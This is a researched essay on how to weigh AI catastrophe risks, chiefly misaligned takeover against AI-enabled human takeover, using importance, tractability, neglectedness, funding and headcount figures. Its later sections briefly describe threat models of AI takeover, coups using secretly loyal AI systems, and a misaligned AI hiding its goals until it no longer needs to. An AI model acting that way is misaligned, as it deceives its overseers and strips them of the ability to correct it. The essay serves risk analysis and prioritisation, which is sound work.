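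A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, then saw no promising way to tackle the core problem in preventing misaligned takeover. Someone who shared this view could attribute nearly all the expected harm to misaligned takeover and still think extra technical research on it was worth little.

### Thresholds, slow starts and hopeless problems

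Some work is worth nothing until it is complete. The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) gives the example of a railway that stops short of its destination, and suggests that parts of AI alignment may be similar. *Against neglectedness* argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to such problems, because if a breakthrough needs a fixed amount of work, somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour contributes equally.

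That is a good objection when people know how much work the breakthrough needs. When they don't, the chance of success again grows with the logarithm of the total work. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 100,000 worker-years, with each doubling equally likely to contain it. If the rest of the world will put in 1,000 worker-years, finm's formula for the chance that another 100 make the difference is ln(1,100 ÷ 1,000) ÷ ln(100,000 ÷ 100), or 1.4%. If the rest of the world will put in 10,000, the chance is 0.14%, so neglect still matters about as much as the simple formula implies.

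A single best guess about the threshold can be very misleading. Somebody certain that it is 1,050 worker-years would expect the extra 100 to solve the problem, which is finm's main worry. Cotton-Barratt replied that the error can also go the other way. Somebody certain that it is 5,000 would think the extra 100 useless, when that work might have a 1.4% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt added that extra work often brings forward a solution that somebody would eventually have found anyway. If the risk has a deadline, though, a solution found after the deadline is no use.

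finm also shows how multiplying averages can go wrong. A box contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible, with less than a 0.1% chance of success, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, which suggests that an attempt is worth $250. It is really worth less than $1, because the large prize and the high chance never come together. The same could happen with an AI risk if the versions of it that would do the most harm are also the hardest to prevent. Multiplying its average harm by its average tractability would then make work on it look far too valuable.

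Returns can also increase before they diminish. Another commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Nobody had spent anything on them at the start of the pandemic, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, since neither sum could get doses to billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable difference. Similarly, if defending against risk B took a team of 300, the 101st worker would achieve little unless another 199 were going to join. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase when a field is very small, but thinks that they usually diminish for whole problems and that increasing returns are more common inside organisations.

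The simple formula breaks down at zero effort, because dividing by zero makes the next worker infinitely valuable. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that any problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Even then, a tiny headcount can be a sign that extra effort would achieve little. In the comments on Kwa's post, a grant researcher said they couldn't recommend funding adaptation to extreme heat, because they found no organisations working on it that could take the money. Perpetual motion machines would be very useful, but hardly anybody works on them because the laws of physics rule them out.

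The formula also gives a wrong answer when its terms describe different problems. *ITN 201*, a 2025 list of pitfalls in these calculations, warns against using a broad version of a problem to estimate importance and a narrow one to estimate neglectedness. Suppose risk B is human takeover of every kind, and only 10 of its 100 workers study military coups. Dividing B's whole 25% by those 10 people gives 2.5 for the next worker, ten times the correct figure. Forethought points out that many people worry about autocracy while very few work on AI-enabled military coups. That is a good reason to look at coup research, but a forecaster comparing it with other work needs to count only the share of harm that comes from coups.

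### Estimating the value directly

John Halstead, then a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argued that these calculations are often unnecessary. What matters is how much good an extra dollar does, and the three fractions together give that figure. If you can estimate it directly, you don't need the size of the whole problem or the amount everyone else spends. A charity that knows what a mosquito net costs and how many deaths it prevents can work out its cost per life saved without knowing how much the world spends on malaria. Halstead thought the three factors were useful for a first look, but that hard, high-stakes decisions need a detailed study of what the work would achieve.

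*Against neglectedness* compares the cancelling terms to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*, which would leave the answer unchanged and add no information. Cotton-Barratt had conceded in the 2016 talk that the factorisation is "mathematically trivial", but argued that the separate terms are easier to interpret and measure. You can look up how many people work on a risk, for example. *tlevin's quick takes* objects that the formula replaces one hard question with two, and that it is often easier to look directly at what more resources would do.

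Some people who use the framework accept much of this. Oehlsen (2024) explains in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, uses the three factors as proxies for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. 80,000 Hours points out that direct estimates are extremely hard for political advocacy, for original research, and in fields where nobody yet knows what works. Most work on AI risk fits at least one of those descriptions, and nobody can count how many AI takeovers past research has prevented.

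*Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, another essay on the framework, argues that there is often no real difference between judging a cause by the three factors and judging the cost-effectiveness of particular projects. For example, to say how tractable human takeover is, someone needs a project in mind, such as testing AI systems for secret loyalties, and some idea of how well it would work.

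Halstead is right that the formula can't settle close comparisons, and 80,000 Hours' scoring rules support this. The organisation scores each problem on each factor, adding two points for every tenfold difference, and then adds up the scores. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on if the gap is at least four points, which is a hundredfold difference. It treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. B's threefold advantage over A in the example comes to about one point.

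Anyone choosing between A and B would therefore need to consider the actual jobs available and their own abilities. According to 80,000 Hours, the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median, so someone who is especially good at work on A should probably choose A.

### Risks that may arrive early

The simple formula divides by present effort, but it should count all the work people will do before the catastrophe arrives. A risk that might arrive in five years will get less total work beforehand than one twenty years away, even if the same number of people work on each today.

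*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a Future of Humanity Institute report, applied this to AI. It compared safety work aimed at roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years. The median guesses of researchers at the institute were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come early as late, and that ten times as much work would get done in time if it came late. They also guessed that a unit of work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came early, because the near future is easier to foresee. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives 3.3, so on these guesses extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, although that case was less than a quarter as likely.

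That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work people do in future. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that attention to a problem grows exponentially, so that 1% more work today means 1% more at every later date. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has had so far, not on how much time is left. The median guess was that the later case had received three times as much work. This gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

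Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two models and concluded only weakly that early scenarios deserved more attention. The inputs were guesses by five to eight people at one institute, and swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the answer. The inputs are also old. In the report, "soon" meant the 20 years to 2035, and Shlegeris's estimate of a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years of 2026 covers almost exactly the rest of that period. The reasoning still applies to any pair of risks with different dates.

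In the example with A and B, suppose B could arrive in 5 years and A in 20, and the headcounts stay the same. B will then get 500 worker-years before it arrives and A will get 18,000, so the next worker-year is twelve times as valuable on B as on A, rather than three times. If A arrives in 5 years and B in 20, A will get 4,500 worker-years and B will get 2,000, so the next worker-year does a third more good on A, even though A is less neglected.

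Work on early scenarios can mislead people about what is likely. Cotton-Barratt worried that too much of this work would suggest confidence that AI was coming soon, and that when AI didn't arrive on schedule, it would be harder to get attention for the later scenario, which the report considered more likely.

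## Counting the effort each risk already receives

Many people describe technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, as neglected. Whether they are right depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. A narrow definition includes a few dozen people, about as many as work on AI-enabled human takeover, while a broad one includes around a thousand. The value of one more worker depends on how many people already work on a risk, so the choice of definition can change which risk that person should work on.

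### What funders spend

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for the largest philanthropic funder in the field.

| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

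Neither row matches a single risk. The AI row combines alignment research, security work and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training newcomers). The biosecurity row covers biological risk in general, not just attacks that use AI.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the funding platform Manifund and last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders who together are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. Even for one funder in one year, the total depends on what it includes. Coefficient Giving reported $351 million for 2025, but its public grants list shows $324 million for its main AI fund, and Manifund's table has $409 million because it adds a second fund for global catastrophic risks.

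Money for preventing misuse is hard to separate from money for other AI risks. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, but that programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, has a clearer purpose. But companies and philanthropists contribute to it, so adding the fund to their own spending totals counts some of the money twice.

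There is no total for human takeover. The GTR AI Safety Fund is the only one of the 13 funders whose profile lists power concentration as a focus. It expects to give about $10 million in 2026, split between power concentration and at least five other subjects.

In 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, estimated that the AI safety and effective altruism communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into work on the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, after adjusting for quality. This is one person's estimate, and it leaves out work done outside those communities.

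### How many people work on each risk

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and made an intuitive guess of the staff numbers at each after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

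Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides technical work by method instead. It counts more than 500 people in "iterative alignment" alone, which means adjusting a model's behaviour through training. That category is almost as large as the whole technical field in the other count, because Arb Research includes the teams that train commercial models at most AI companies. Both counts date from 2025 and are presented as counts of safety work.

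Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people test whether AI models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and that more than 100 build safeguards that detect and block harmful requests. These figures are a minimum because the review deliberately leaves out most work on misuse.

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, and even fewer who do so full time. It adds that many people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work on concentrated power without focusing on AI.

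### The dispute over "almost nobody"

In June 2026, *PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026) argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The forum post lists the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably the newly announced organisation Sequent, and scattered academics and independent researchers. It doesn't count most of the field's other work, including testing what models can do, assessing risks, policy, and "control", which means limiting the damage an AI system could do if it were misaligned.

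Nguyen and Barnett wanted to correct people who assumed that most AI safety researchers work on alignment. They did not call this division of labour a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. They later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative", narrowed it, and said they had no strong opinion about exactly where to draw the line.

One reader replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, on how training carries over to new situations, and on what happens inside a model. The reader argued that many lessons from today's models will still matter for stronger ones, but conceded that far more investment goes into incremental improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of capability, and that there is a real chance the incremental methods break down when AI improves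 very quickly.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether work on current models helps to align superintelligent ones, and hardly at all about who is doing what. A defender of the narrow count suggested in the same discussion that researchers who work on current models drift towards methods that succeed only because those models are weak. If so, counting these researchers makes the problem look less neglected than it is. But if their work helps even a little, leaving them out is also wrong. Suppose 50 people do work that everyone accepts as relevant and another 550 do work that is a fifth as useful. Their combined effort is then equivalent to 160 people doing the accepted work, compared with 50 if the others are left out and 600 if everyone is counted equally.

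### Choices that change the count

Company staff are the hardest to count from outside. Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought its figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. Its author agreed that the method could miss large numbers of staff who work on safety only some of the time. A reader of another copy of the post pointed out that the non-technical count included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

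Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so its safety teams would have had fewer than 150 people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The percentages compare safety work with the companies' other work, but a forecaster comparing two risks needs the number of people working on each.

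Useful research may also go by another name. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as alignment research and, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, has since become part of mainstream machine learning. A search for "alignment researchers" would miss most of the people who now improve this method. In the same history, foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the field's notable events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This drop fits Nguyen and Barnett's complaint, although the number of people working on foundations and strategy could still have grown if the whole field grew enough.

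Counting academics in full would also be a mistake, because many of them are working on a different problem. In an earlier forum debate, one participant thought that not having the risk in mind might make research 10% less useful, but would not have been too surprised if the loss was 98%. On those figures, 1,000 academics in related fields could be equivalent to anywhere from 20 to 900 dedicated researchers. 80,000 Hours usually avoids the problem by counting only direct effort and adjusting for the rest when it judges tractability. If outsiders are already making most of the progress, doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem. A forecaster can count academics at a discount or count only direct effort, as long as they use the same method for every risk.

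Some work reduces several risks at once. An audit for hidden goals in an AI system could find goals that arose by accident or a secret loyalty that somebody planted. 80,000 Hours lists such audits among the promising defences against human takeover. If "a few dozen" means 36 people, and a tenth of the 600 technical researchers' work also helps prevent human takeover, that work adds the equivalent of 60 people, for a total of 96. The gap in effort between the two risks then shrinks from about 17 times to about 6.

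The broad definition of effort has to apply to both risks. Otherwise, an advocate for work on preventing human takeover could make that work look more neglected by counting every engineer who improves a chatbot's behaviour as an alignment researcher, while leaving out every constitutional lawyer and election monitor. An advocate for alignment could do the opposite.

Expected future effort also counts. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Even $20 billion would equal almost eleven years of giving at the 2026 rate. But the post adds that very few people are available to find and check projects, so much of this money may arrive late or not at all. How it will be divided among the risks is also unknown.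 The field working on human takeover is so small that even a small fraction of the money would transform it.

### From the narrow count to the broad one

The table compares four counts of the people working on misaligned takeover with the 36 assumed to work on human takeover.

| Who counts | People | Compared with human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on eight theoretical approaches | 14–73 | 0.4–2 times as many |
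| People doing direct alignment work | about 300 | 8 times |
| Everyone in technical AI safety | 600 | 17 times |
| The same, corrected for undercounting | 900–1,200 | 25–33 times |

The top row is the sum of Arb Research's ranges for approaches that try to understand or guarantee the behaviour of powerful AI mathematically. The sum is rough because the review gives no figure for one of the main theoretical approaches and lists some researchers under more than one approach. The second row treats "a few hundred" as 300. The last row uses a reader's suggestion that the current field count might be 50% to 100% too low, because the count's author kept revising past figures upwards.

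Using the third row instead of the top row makes misaligned takeover appear 8 to 43 times less neglected, even though the same people are doing the same work. MacAskill's range of 10 to 100 fits the bottom two rows but not the top two.

The choice of whom to count matters even to people who agree about the danger. Take the forecaster who gave misaligned takeover 60% of the expected harm and human takeover 30%, and suppose the two are equally tractable. If all 600 technical researchers count, the next person does about eight times as much good by working on human takeover. If only the theoretical researchers count and there are 73 of them, the two options do equal good. If there are only 14, the next person does five times as much good by joining the theoretical work on misaligned takeover. A shortage of theoretical researchers doesn't justify taking a job in model testing, because that job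 does nothing to fill it.

Given these figures, it is hard to defend the claim that technical alignment as a whole is more neglected than human takeover. A particular kind of alignment research may plausibly be as neglected as human takeover, but how much this matters for careers and funding depends on the unproven view that most other alignment work won't help.

### When a field grows

Judgements about neglect go out of date quickly. In 2022, an estimated 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work. *What happened to the “only 400 people work in AI safety”*, a forum thread about that figure, now directs readers to the newer estimate of 1,100. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, an additional technical researcher added half as much value in 2025 as in 2022, and an additional non-technical worker a fifth as much. Part of the increase is not real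 growth, though, because the newer count includes organisations that the older one missed.

Nguyen and Barnett's post needed revisiting within weeks, because in July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. That grant is almost as large as everything the funder committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

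Funding and the number of people working on a risk can also grow at different rates. Coefficient Giving expects its total AI funding to almost triple in 2026, whereas the number of technical researchers had been growing by about 21% a year. It also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. The value of an extra dollar has therefore probably fallen faster than the value of an extra skilled researcher, so a donor and a graduate may need different answers about how neglected the same risk is.

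Growth in spending affects the choice between two risks only if spending on one grows faster than spending on the other. Coefficient Giving's spending on both AI and biosecurity roughly doubled in 2025. By the simple formula, that halved the value of the next dollar in each. AI still received between five and six times as much as biosecurity, so the comparison hardly changed.

These increases don't show how the expected harm is divided between the risks. Coefficient Giving said it was expanding because powerful AI may arrive sooner than expected, new donors may appear, and organisations need time to hire. Those would be good reasons to spend more whether misaligned takeover made up 80% of the expected harm or 20%. Hiring more people also doesn't show that the new work has made misaligned takeover less likely.

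A low headcount doesn't show a risk's share either. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* observes that relatively few organisations work on the problem, "making this issue both important and neglected". The small number of organisations is evidence that the issue is neglected, but not that it is important. The post argues separately that it is important because such a concentration of power could disempower most people severely and for a long time. That argument would be just as strong if thousands of people were working to prevent it.

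## When neglect does make a catastrophe more likely

When preventive work would help, neglecting it makes a catastrophe more likely. A city that halves its number of fire inspectors should expect more fires. Similarly, the small number of people working on AI-enabled human takeover may be a reason to think it more likely, as well as a reason to join them. How much a forecaster should raise their estimate depends on how much the missing work would have achieved and whether the estimate already accounts for its absence.

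### The level of a risk and its slope

The level of the risk, R(e), is the probability of the catastrophe given an amount e of preventive effort. The marginal value of work, measured in probability, is how much R falls when e rises by one unit, which is the downward slope of R.

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses such a curve for the risk that AI causes human extinction. In his main example, the risk over the next decade is 1% if nobody spends anything on prevention. Spending can never remove half of that, and each year's worth of GDP spent on prevention halves what is left of the other half. So

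risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^y

where y is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Jones calculates that people who cared only about their own lives should spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention for ten years, which makes y equal to 1.58. The risk then falls from 1% to 0.67%, and the next dollar averts only a third as much risk as the first one did. The level has dropped by a third and the slope by two thirds. Jones's inputs are rough assumptions, and he tries a wide range of them.

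### Four assumptions about effort

A stated probability is one point on this curve. Its author may have assumed that preventive work stops, continues at its present level, grows as the author expects, or reaches a very large scale. A figure quoted on its own doesn't show which assumption the author made.

Rohin Shah, who now leads AI safety research at Google DeepMind, has estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about how much work goes into preventing it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 2019 interview, he guessed that there was about a 10% chance that AI systems working against humanity would wipe it out if "longtermists", people who give great weight to the distant future, did nothing more about the problem. In later online comments he guessed 5% with the work he expected longtermists to do, and 3% or 4% with a great deal more. He called the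 5% "very made up", and after thinking more about sudden jumps in AI's abilities he soon raised it to about 9%, and the 10% to about 15%. Even the estimate without longtermists assumed some preventive work, because Shah expected other AI researchers to fix problems as they noticed them.

Shah also compared his original 10% with an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe if people developed human-level AI this century. Ord had allowed for the possibility that humanity would start taking the risk very seriously, so the fair comparison was with Shah's 5%, and the two estimates differed by a factor of four rather than two.

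Some estimates of the risk of misaligned takeover vary even more with the assumptions. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave similarly different estimates in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thought AI systems would more likely than not turn on humans "under current conditions", but put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% under the verified US–China slowdown that his group recommends. Someone could quote either estimate as Kokotajlo's view of the danger.

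An estimate that assumes the expected level of effort is an average over several possible futures. The table shows how Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, rated five ways the United States might respond to advanced AI from 2029, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The last column gives the range of odds from five members of the project.

| Response | Chance of misaligned takeover | Odds that it happens |
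|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's AI programme to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| Gain time through domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

If we weight each response by the middle of its range and leave out other possibilities, such as an indefinite halt, the average is about 61%. That is more than twice the figure for the slowdown, because the slowdown is unlikely and so gets little weight. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers.

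### Comparing risks at the same level of effort

Suppose a forecaster gives misaligned takeover a 30% chance if nobody does any further work to prevent it, and a 15% chance with the work the forecaster expects. The forecaster also gives human takeover a 10% chance with expected work. If the two are equally bad and we ignore misuse, a reader who compares the 30% with the 10% will conclude that misaligned takeover makes up 75% (30/40) of the total risk. The share is 60% (15/25) if both figures assume expected work.

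Comparing the two risks with no further work on either is also legitimate, but it requires another estimate for human takeover. If only a few dozen people will ever work on preventing it, its probability without them might rise from 10% to 11%. Misaligned takeover would then account for 30/41, or 73%, of the combined probability.

When a risk gets little work, the estimates with and without that work are usually similar. Mixing assumptions therefore tends to exaggerate whichever risk gets more work. But an advocate for work on human takeover could make the same mistake by imagining a world without courts, elections or a professional army, and comparing the chance of a coup in that world with the 15% estimate for misaligned takeover.

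### A survey about preventable risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and research groups at Oxford and Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 answers.

Both questions were about the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research"; the median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. In the second, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended; the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

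A note explained what "enough" meant in the first question. Respondents were to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort. One example was 10,000 top researchers, whose brains were emulated on computers, working together for 200 years of their own time before anyone built human-level AI. That is two million researcher-years, which would take the 600 technical researchers counted in 2025 more than 3,000 years.

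The second question therefore asks for the level of risk from misaligned AI at the effort people expect. The first asks how much risk would disappear if technical research grew from the expected amount to an enormous one. Some respondents gave very different answers to the two:

- One answered 20% and 90%, because technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient.
- One answered 26% and 66%. Even if researchers solved the problem, developers might apply the solution badly or not at all. Safe systems might also lose out to more capable ones, or there might be no solution to find.
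- One answered 20% and 50%, because work on how developers deploy AI seemed very important but didn't count as technical research.

The first of these people thought a catastrophe from misaligned AI was very likely and that research alone would remove only a small part of the risk. Quoting their 20% as the probability of catastrophe would make them sound like an optimist. The 20% isn't the marginal value of research either, because it is their estimate of what two million researcher-years would achieve, not what one more researcher would.

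One respondent gave a higher answer to the first question (73%) than to the second (70%), because technical research might solve problems with AI other than misalignment. Respondents also imagined different levels of effort. One who answered 50% to the first question had pictured much better alignment research, but not an ideal effort. Another thought that a civilisation willing to do so much research first would also be willing to delay AI, and that this patience would remove most of the risk.

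The averages are a poor guide to what the whole field believed, because answers ran from about 2% to 98% and only 38% of those invited replied. On the second question, MIRI staff gave a mean of 80%, while people who named another organisation gave 28%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would answer above 10% to something close to the first question, but only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did. Still, the survey clearly shows that the same person can give very different numbers for the risk and for the preventable part of it. In a separate survey that year, the median chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 10% to 25% when respondents imagined no further work by longtermists and people with similar ideas.

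### When neglect counts once and when it counts twice

A simple formula for the curve is

R = R0 × e^(−b)

where e is still effort, not the mathematical constant, and R0 is the risk at one unit of effort. The exponent b measures how well the work succeeds: 1% more effort removes about b% of the remaining risk. Differentiating gives the marginal value,

b × R0 × e^(−b−1) = b × R ÷ e

which is the earlier rule of importance times tractability divided by effort, with R as the probability in importance and b as tractability.

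Less effort makes R larger and the e in the denominator smaller, and both effects belong in the result. The table compares two risks with the same R0 and b, one of which gets a tenth as much effort as the other.

| b | Probability of the neglected risk | Value of the next worker on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 times as high | 10 times as high |
| 0.3 | 2 times as high | 20 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high | 100 times as high |

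The top row uses a figure that Jones suggests as a plausible minimum for spending on AI risk. If that figure is right, a tenfold shortage of effort gives us almost no reason to think a risk is more likely, though it is an excellent reason to work on it. Neglect is strong evidence of a higher probability only when the missing work would have been very effective.

Suppose that in the middle row, 1,000 people work on the first risk, which has a probability of 10%, and 100 work on the second, which has a probability of 20%. A forecaster who knew about the 100 workers when estimating 20% has already allowed for neglect. If the forecaster then doubles the estimate to 40% because of an article about how small the field is, they count the same shortage twice. The second risk's share of the two risks' total probability rises from 67% to 80%, and the next worker on it seems 40 times as valuable as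 the next worker on the first risk, instead of the correct 20 times.

The article would be a good reason to change the estimate if the forecaster had thought more people worked on the second risk. If they gave it 10% because they thought 1,000 people worked on it, they should raise the estimate to 20% when they learn that only 100 do.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if R and e come from different assumptions. In the misaligned takeover example, combining the 30% risk if no further work is done with the effort people are expected to make would double the apparent value of the next worker. The difference between the 30% and the 15% doesn't give that value either. If past work amounts to one unit and expected work brings the total to eight, halving the risk implies that b is a third. The seven extra units avert 15 percentage points, an average of about 2.1 each, but one more unit would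 avert only about 0.6.

In an interview that Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, Paul Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He thought that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut this to 5% because the problem was so neglected. Neglect was his reason for thinking that more work would help a lot, not his reason for the 10% estimate.

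There is also an economic reason to expect too little prevention. In the online discussion of Shah's estimates, another participant pointed out that most countries would bear less than 1% of the harm from a global catastrophe, even counting only people alive today, so each has too little reason to pay to prevent it. Shah agreed, but replied that this only made the risk higher than it "should" be, not high in absolute terms. He thought the right level was certainly below 1%. A 3% risk could therefore result from serious neglect and still be much smaller than a 15% risk that thousands of people were working on.

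### Avoiding takeover without a larger field

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that neglect does not make AI takeover certain. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding it even if the groups focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. He was roughly estimating the odds at the present level of safety effort, because companies and governments would still do safety work for their own reasons.

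The argument has two steps. First, developers might find it fairly easy to make roughly human-level AI safe. For example, they could train some AI systems to look for dangers in others, and they might test their products heavily just to avoid lawsuits. Second, safe systems might greatly outnumber dangerous ones and help with research, security and monitoring before anyone built something much more powerful. Karnofsky stressed that this would take luck, and that the first step might be "fiendishly hard".

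Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might pass human level too quickly for safe systems to help, even human-level systems might need dangerous ambitions to work well, or a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. Karnofsky thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. But if each independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one was enough to cause a takeover, humanity would have only a 22% chance of avoiding it. That fits the claim of "better than 10%", but takeover would still be very likely.

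Part of the case is also out of date. Karnofsky was reassured that the models of the time were trained with little reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for its results, but he expected this to change. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Wiblin that developers were by then using reinforcement learning on tasks lasting up to a week. He still thought this was more likely to teach a model to seek quick rewards than to make it seek power over the long term.

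Karnofsky pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, on which effort achieves most in the middle, so he did not think a fair chance of survival made extra work less valuable. On the standard logistic version of that curve, a small improvement that adds 2.5 percentage points when the chance of success is 50% adds only 0.9 when it is 10%, and 0.1 when it is 1%. If the curve has this shape, a badly neglected risk could be very likely while extra work on it has little value, the reverse of what the simple formula predicts.

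### When danger attracts effort

The size of a danger can also affect how much effort goes into it, just as large fires attract more fire engines than small ones. A risk may have few people working on it because those who looked into it found little to worry about. Its R0 would then be lower than that of a risk many people work on, and the small number of people working on it would be weak evidence of a low probability.

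This link also depends on how much work people will do in future. The four researchers whose interviews Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter were fairly optimistic, partly because they expected mainstream AI researchers to work on the problem as evidence of it appeared. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, thought a hundred or so people were enough for now, since work would achieve much more once there was a concrete design. If that is right, a shortage of researchers today raises the eventual risk only slightly.

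Kokotajlo replies, in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, that the worst failures may stay hidden. A capable AI system that knew it was misaligned could conceal this until it no longer needed to, so developers would get no warning to respond to. A coup that depends on secretly loyal AI systems could also come without warning. A failed biological attack, by contrast, would be hard to miss. The expected response to a risk should therefore be larger when small, visible failures are likely to come first.

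Even a visible danger may not attract the kind of work needed to prevent it. Shah told Wiblin that AI could speed up technical safety research about as much as other AI research, but that governance might fall behind, partly because people in governance may not want to use AI in the same way. A lag in governance would matter more for human takeover than for misaligned takeover if preventing human takeover depends mainly on laws and institutions.

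A forecaster who expects warnings to bring in more researchers has already lowered the estimate to account for those researchers. Suppose the forecaster reached the 15% for misaligned takeover by assuming that an alarming incident will happen and that the field will then double. When both happen, the estimate should stay near 15%. Cutting it to 12% because the field has doubled would count the new researchers twice.

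## Identifying which question a published figure answers

Published figures are rarely labeled to show whether they measure expected harm or the value of more work. A headline about experts' "top AI risk" might refer to the most likely catastrophe, the one that worries the most people, or the one the experts would send a new colleague to work on. Readers can find out by looking up the question the experts answered.

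### A short test

Once you have the exact wording, check four things:

1. What is the number a percentage of? It could be a chance, a part of the total risk, or a fraction of the people who answered.
2. Did the question tell people to assume something, for example that a catastrophe has already happened?
3. Which causes does it cover?
4. Suppose twice as many people were already working on the risk, and it was still just as dangerous. Would a sensible answer change? If so, the question is about where to add effort.

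Most figures are one of five kinds.

| Kind of figure | Typical question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe? | Which cause is likeliest |
| Conditional share | If AI causes a catastrophe, what will the cause have been? | How likely a catastrophe is |
| Level of concern | How much does this worry you? | Whether the risk is likely, severe or neglected |
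| Priority ranking | Where should the next person work? | How much harm to expect from each risk |
| Wish for more or less effort | Should this risk get more resources than it does now? | How much harm to expect from the risk |

The probability of a catastrophe from one cause is the total probability of catastrophe multiplied by that cause's share of it. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and thinks half of those catastrophes would be misaligned takeovers, gives misaligned takeover a 10% chance. This works only if both figures cover the same outcome and period and come from the same people. A level of concern, a ranking or a wish for more effort cannot be converted into a probability.

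### Headline probabilities

A single p(doom) figure is a total probability. Axios reported estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. None of these figures separates the risk that people weaponise AI from the risk that they lose control of it. Hinton warned that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

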